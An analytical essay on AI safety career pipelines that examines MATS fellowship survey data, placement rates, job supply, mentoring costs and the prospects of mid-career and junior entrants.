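Bergal concludes that deliberate efforts make a big difference to people's careers. The survey answers show that these programmes are a common part of how people enter the field, but not how many would have entered without them, because the team mostly surveyed people who already had.

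Suppose 1,000 students join university groups, and 200 of them later work in the field and name their group as an influence. The groups added 20 people if 180 of the 200 would have entered the field anyway, but 180 people if only 20 would have. The survey results would be the same in both cases. They also leave out the other 800 students, some of whom may have lost interest because of the group. The 60% figure is also weak evidence on whether programmes produce results within a year, because an important influence can take longer to have an effect.

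Comparing people who just got into a programme with people who just missed out would be a much better test. MATS could do this, since for summer 2026 it made 126 offers and put another 63 applicants on a waiting list. If it checked on both groups two years later, the difference would give a reasonable estimate of what the programme added, although some people on the waiting list will have joined MATS later or gone to another fellowship.

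### What happens to MATS alumni?

MATS (2024) surveyed people from its first four programmes, which ran between winter 2021–22 and summer 2023. Of the 72 who replied, 49% were working or interning in alignment or AI control, another 29% were doing alignment research independently, and 1.4% were working on AI capabilities. Independent research is less secure than a job, and one respondent called it "incredibly grueling and lonesome".

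The 72 respondents were 46% of alumni, which implies about 157 alumni in total. The share of all alumni doing alignment research could be anywhere from 36%, if no non-respondents were doing it, to 90%, if all of them were. It is probably below the 78% found among respondents, because people who have left a field are less likely to fill in a survey about it.

Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS, has since reported that 80% of pre-2025 participants work on AI safety and that 10% have founded an organisation or team. MATS now reports on its website that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni work in "AI alignment, transparency, and security". The second figure includes people who finished more recently and may be based on a different definition of the field, so the slight drop doesn't necessarily mean that jobs have become harder to find.

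MATS followed up with the scholars who stayed for an extension in spring 2024 and found that 61% were working full-time on AI safety within five months. Another 22% were doing some safety-related work. Most had started in January, so a majority had full-time work in the field within about a year of starting. MATS had chosen these scholars for the extension based on their mentors' endorsements, their research plans and whether they had won outside funding, so the rate for everyone who starts a fellowship is presumably lower.

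Mentors were more confident that fellows could write a strong paper than that a fellowship is enough to get them hired by a leading company. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* (Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) reports what mentors thought 56 scholars could achieve in the next year if they wanted to. Mentors expected that 77% could write a first-author paper for a top conference, but only 41% could get an offer from an AI lab's safety team.

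The same retrospective reports how scholars rated their own research taste, from 1 to 10, at the start and end of the ten-week programme. A score of 5 meant they could tell when they were stuck but not necessarily find a better direction, and 8 meant they could usually find and pursue good directions on their own. The average score rose by 1.35, a little under half the distance between those two levels. These are self-ratings, but they suggest that one fellowship usually improves judgement without making someone independent.

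Fellowships provide credentials and connections as well as skills. In a later alumni survey reported by MATS (2026), 32 people credited the programme with improving their research or technical skills, 30 said it had strengthened their résumé, 24 mentioned professional connections and 21 a mentor's reference. A better résumé helps a fellow get a job, but the field gains nothing if the employer would otherwise have hired someone just as good. MATS treats the results as an upper bound on its impact because successful alumni were more likely to reply.

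### Are there enough jobs?

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of published work on hiring in the field, projects that 2,000–2,500 people will finish technical research fellowships in 2026. It also reports that many of these programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants. The acceptance rates come from the author's own research, which was unpublished when the review came out.

MATS accepts a larger share, despite being the best-known programme. It received 2,203 applications for summer 2026 and made offers on 5.7% of them, according to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026). For winter 2023–24 it accepted 15% of 429 applicants. Rates like these make it look harder to get into the field than it is, because people apply to several programmes. Someone with an independent 3% chance at each of ten programmes would have a 26% chance of getting into at least one.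 The chances aren't actually independent, so strong applicants may get several offers and others none.

Programmes also find it hard to tell who will do well. MATS (2026) compared applications with mentors' later ratings and found that the information in the applications explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings in three cohorts. Scores on a standard coding test helped predict who would be admitted, but not how mentors later rated them. MATS could only check this for people it had admitted, many of whom had high scores, which makes a relationship harder to detect. Still, the difficulty of predicting performance is a problem for anyone who hopes to train only the newcomers who can keep up with AI.

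In *Where do AI safety fellows go?*, the best attempt to answer that question, Clay examined more than 600 profiles of people from nine fellowships and found that about 80% appeared to work in AI safety. Clay extracted the data quickly with AI tools, had no formal definition of safety work, and described the results as directional. The data also covered only alumni who listed the fellowship on LinkedIn, which Clay estimated was a third to a half of them. If half listed it, the share of all alumni working in the field could be anything from 40% to 90%. About 11% of the people in the data had gone on to another fellowship.

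An 80% placement rate would be very hard to sustain at the current scale. If 2,000 people finish fellowships this year and 80% find work in the field, they will need 1,600 positions. The 2025 count found about 1,100 people in the whole field, technical and non-technical. Even if the true number was twice that and the whole field grew by 21% a year, as the technical part has, it would add about 460 positions. Departures will open some existing jobs, and new money may speed up growth. Even so, the field will have to expand much faster than before, or many of this year's fellows will do independent research, take another fellowship or leave the field.

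This makes the cost of putting one more person into a safety job hard to estimate. Kidd said in a fundraising appeal for 2026 that each additional MATS fellow costs $40,800. Dividing by the 80% who stay in the field gives $51,000 per person. If half of those people would have found safety work without MATS, the cost is $102,000 for each person MATS adds to the field, but nobody knows whether half is right. Costs have also risen. The stipend and computing budget that MATS now advertises come to $43,200 per fellow before housing, food or staff. None of these figures includes the mentors' time, so none is a sound estimate of the cost per placement.

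### What employers told MATS

In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, most of them in technical AI safety, about the people they needed. Their main complaint was that they had too few senior researchers to supervise the juniors who wanted to join. An organisation could have money for another post and still be unable to fill it, because each senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors well.

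Employers had responded by becoming extremely selective. They looked for people who could work with little supervision from the start, and they most trusted their own experience of working with a candidate or a recommendation from a colleague whose judgement they knew. Fellowships are useful to employers because they let a mentor watch someone work for three months. Some employers thought even that was too short to distinguish an independent researcher from someone who does well only under close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many people but produce less research.

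Employers also said experienced engineers got much more out of AI coding tools than juniors did. A senior engineer could see when an agent had designed something badly and tell it what to change. Juniors often accepted the code as it was, and somebody later had to rewrite it. The employers expected that within two to five years they would need fewer juniors for technical execution and more people who have research taste and can direct AI systems.

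At the time, most technical teams still preferred to hire "iterators", MATS's term for researchers who quickly run experiments on an existing agenda. But most of the technical organisations expected "connectors", who come up with new lines of research, to become more valuable within two years. Trainees who prepare to be iterators may therefore be training for jobs that employers expect to cut.

Two to five years from the interviews is late 2027 to late 2030. That estimate may already be too long, because OpenAI's agents have since doubled their success rate on research tasks of two to four hours. Yet the employers were describing what they expected to do, and MATS presents the report as impressions, "not a quantitative study". MATS also chose whom to interview and trains the people these employers hire. It published a similar report in 2024, based on 31 interviews by yams, Jones and colleagues.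 When a reader asked how accurate the employers' earlier predictions had been, Teichman replied that MATS hadn't formally checked. His impression was that the categories still made sense, but that labs now wanted iterators with exceptional research taste.

Evidence from 2026 mostly agrees with the interviews but isn't very independent of them. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* also found a shortage of senior researchers and a shift away from juniors, but relied heavily on Teichman's report for both findings. It mentions BlueDot research that reached a similar conclusion about senior staff. Its most concrete hiring data come from an analysis of the 80,000 Hours job board, where nearly half of the posts at AI labs listed information security skills. This shows demand for specialists, but not how many juniors the labs hire. Kairos and Constellation, which both run training programmes, argued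 in spring 2026 that one of the largest gaps was for generalists such as programme managers, operations staff and founders.

### What a mentor gives up

Arguments about fellowships, including the break-even calculation, usually leave out the mentor's time. Mentors could otherwise spend that time on research or on directing AI agents.

In the MATS programme of winter 2023–24, the average scholar reported communicating with their mentor for about three hours a week, and the median was two. Rocket and colleagues also asked mentors about taking one more scholar, and 95% said it would slow down their own projects. Expectations have not changed much. In MATS's *Autumn 2026* programme, for example, the Alignment Research Center offers each fellow at least an hour a week and says two or three hours is not uncommon.

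A small calculation shows when this time is repaid. Suppose a mentor spends three hours a week on a fellow for 12 weeks, or 36 hours in total, and the fellow produces nothing useful in that period. The fellow then works 40 hours a week on alignment and still needs some supervision. Let r be the value of one mentor hour measured in trainee hours, and s the weekly hours of supervision after the fellowship. The mentor's time is paid back after

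weeks of work = 36 × r / (40 − s × r)

| Value of a mentor hour (r) | Two hours of supervision a week | One hour of supervision a week |
|---|---|---|
| 5 trainee hours | 6 weeks | 5 weeks |
| 10 trainee hours | 18 weeks | 12 weeks |
| 15 trainee hours | 54 weeks | 22 weeks |
| 20 trainee hours | Never | 36 weeks |

If an hour of a mentor's time is worth five hours of a fellow's, the fellow's work makes up for the mentoring within two months. If it is worth 20, a fellow who needs two hours of supervision a week never makes up for it, because the supervision uses up as much value as they produce. Supervision after the fellowship matters more than the fellowship itself, which helps to explain why employers insist on people who can work alone. If only half of the fellows do alignment work because of the programme, making up for the mentoring takes twice as long in every case.

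AI could raise the ratio. Suppose agents triple what a mentor can achieve in an hour but don't help a trainee who can't yet judge their work. A ratio of 5 then becomes 15. At two hours of supervision a week, the trainee would take 54 weeks after the fellowship to make up for the mentor's time, instead of 6. That is 66 weeks from the first day of the fellowship. For someone whose median estimate for automation is two years away, there's about a 36% chance that automation arrives before then, compared with 11% at a ratio of 5.

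If AI helps both people equally, the ratio doesn't change. The employers' comments suggest that AI currently helps senior engineers more than junior ones, but they were talking about code, and nobody has measured the ratio for alignment research. The ratio would also fall as the trainee learned. If human oversight becomes the main limit on progress, as in the future that *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* describes, a mentor's time will be very valuable, but a trainee who learns to oversee agents well, and not just to run experiments, will become as valuable as the mentor.

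The calculation understates fellows' value in one respect, since many of them produce useful research during the programme. One MATS mentor said a benchmarking project had gone ahead only because of the fellows. But far fewer mentors said MATS had advanced their own research agenda than had expected it to. Mentors also get better at mentoring, and one estimated that the programme had made them able to supervise more people three to six months sooner.

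Programmes can also take over some of the mentor's work. MATS employs research managers who meet fellows every week, find out what is holding them up and report to the mentor. The median mentor said this had saved four hours over the programme and valued it at $3,000. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* points out that a good research manager doesn't have to be a great researcher, so the field could recruit them from a larger pool. AI tutors may reduce the demands on mentors too, at least for questions with clear answers.

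### Entrants with more experience

An engineer with ten years of experience can already navigate a large codebase and recognise bad design, and may have managed people. If a junior in the calculation above has a ratio of 10 and needs two hours of supervision a week, an experienced entrant whose work is worth twice as much and who needs only one hour has a ratio of 5. The experienced entrant's work makes up for the mentor's time in 5 weeks, compared with 18 for the junior.

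These people usually lack knowledge of AI safety. One proposal for recruiting them suggests that about a week of reading and a weekend workshop would cover it reasonably well. That may be enough for someone who will run an organisation's finances, but not for someone who will choose research projects. Someone who replied to the proposal doubted that people could pick up more than a shallow version of the field's different perspectives so quickly.

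For management jobs, it also matters which skills a candidate already has. One experienced hiring manager would choose a researcher who had learned to manage over a professional manager new to AI safety, because the hiring manager could train the researcher to lead a team but couldn't teach the professional manager enough of the technical side to set priorities. A former civil servant agreed, having seen non-technical people drop out of mathematics training. Both would presumably be happier with an experienced machine-learning engineer, who already has the technical background.

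Experience elsewhere doesn't reliably predict performance either. At one organisation, several candidates with impressive operations backgrounds did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obviously suitable background did well by setting sensible priorities and using independent judgement.

Many people in this group want to move into AI safety. In interviews with 18 professionals trying to do so, most with long careers behind them, 13 called it the most complicated career change they had ever made. One went through eight hiring stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. Employers receive hundreds of applications for a single post, yet some posts stay empty for months. This is partly because employers trust recommendations from people they know, which a newcomer from another industry can't easily get. Fellowships solve this problem for students, but someone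 with a family and a well-paid job may not want to leave that job for a three-month stipend with no promise of work afterwards.

This delay matters a lot if automation is close. A junior who spends three months in a fellowship and a senior engineer who spends eight months applying may start useful work at about the same time, even though the engineer needed much less training. Shorter hiring processes and paid trials could help more than another course. Mid-career entrants also have more to lose if AI soon takes over the job, because they give up a higher salary to try it.

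### Where will senior researchers come from?

If juniors use up scarce supervision and AI can do their work, an employer has good reason to stop hiring them. But many of today's senior alignment researchers learned to judge experiments by running a lot of them as juniors.

Suppose a field has 100 senior researchers and a tenth of them leave each year. If nobody replaces them, 59 are left after five years. If juniors take five years to become research leads, as Gleave and colleagues estimated, an employer that noticed the shortage in 2029 and began hiring juniors again would have no new leads until about 2034. Someone who expects AI to take over all the research in 2028 needn't worry about this. But if the median date is around 2038, as Ord estimates, the field would be short of experienced people in years when it probably still needed them.

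A single employer has little incentive to prevent this, because it pays for the supervision and the person it trains may leave for another organisation. Funders are better placed to pay, since they benefit wherever the person ends up, and fellowships already spread some of the cost. But money can't directly create more mentor time, so judging a fellowship by its placement rate undervalues one that produces people who later supervise others. If two mentors each train one person to supervise others within three years, the number of mentors doubles, though the original two will probably have done less of their own research in the meantime.

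Mid-career hiring postpones the problem for some kinds of work. When an alignment organisation hires a senior security engineer, another industry has already paid for that person's first ten years of experience. Software companies can supply such engineers and managers as long as they keep training their own juniors, but only the alignment field produces people who have spent years learning which alignment experiments are misleading.

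Employers could also have new researchers predict an experiment's result before agents run it, look for the reason when the prediction fails, and defend a decision about what to try next, instead of writing code that an agent can write. This is closer to the work that employers told MATS they will need. It also demands more of mentors than reviewing code does, because they have to point out errors in the trainee's judgement. MATS's interviewees suggested that mentors give each fellow a structured assessment of research taste, independence and communication as well as speed. That would at least show the next employer whether the fellow had learned to do more than carry out instructions.
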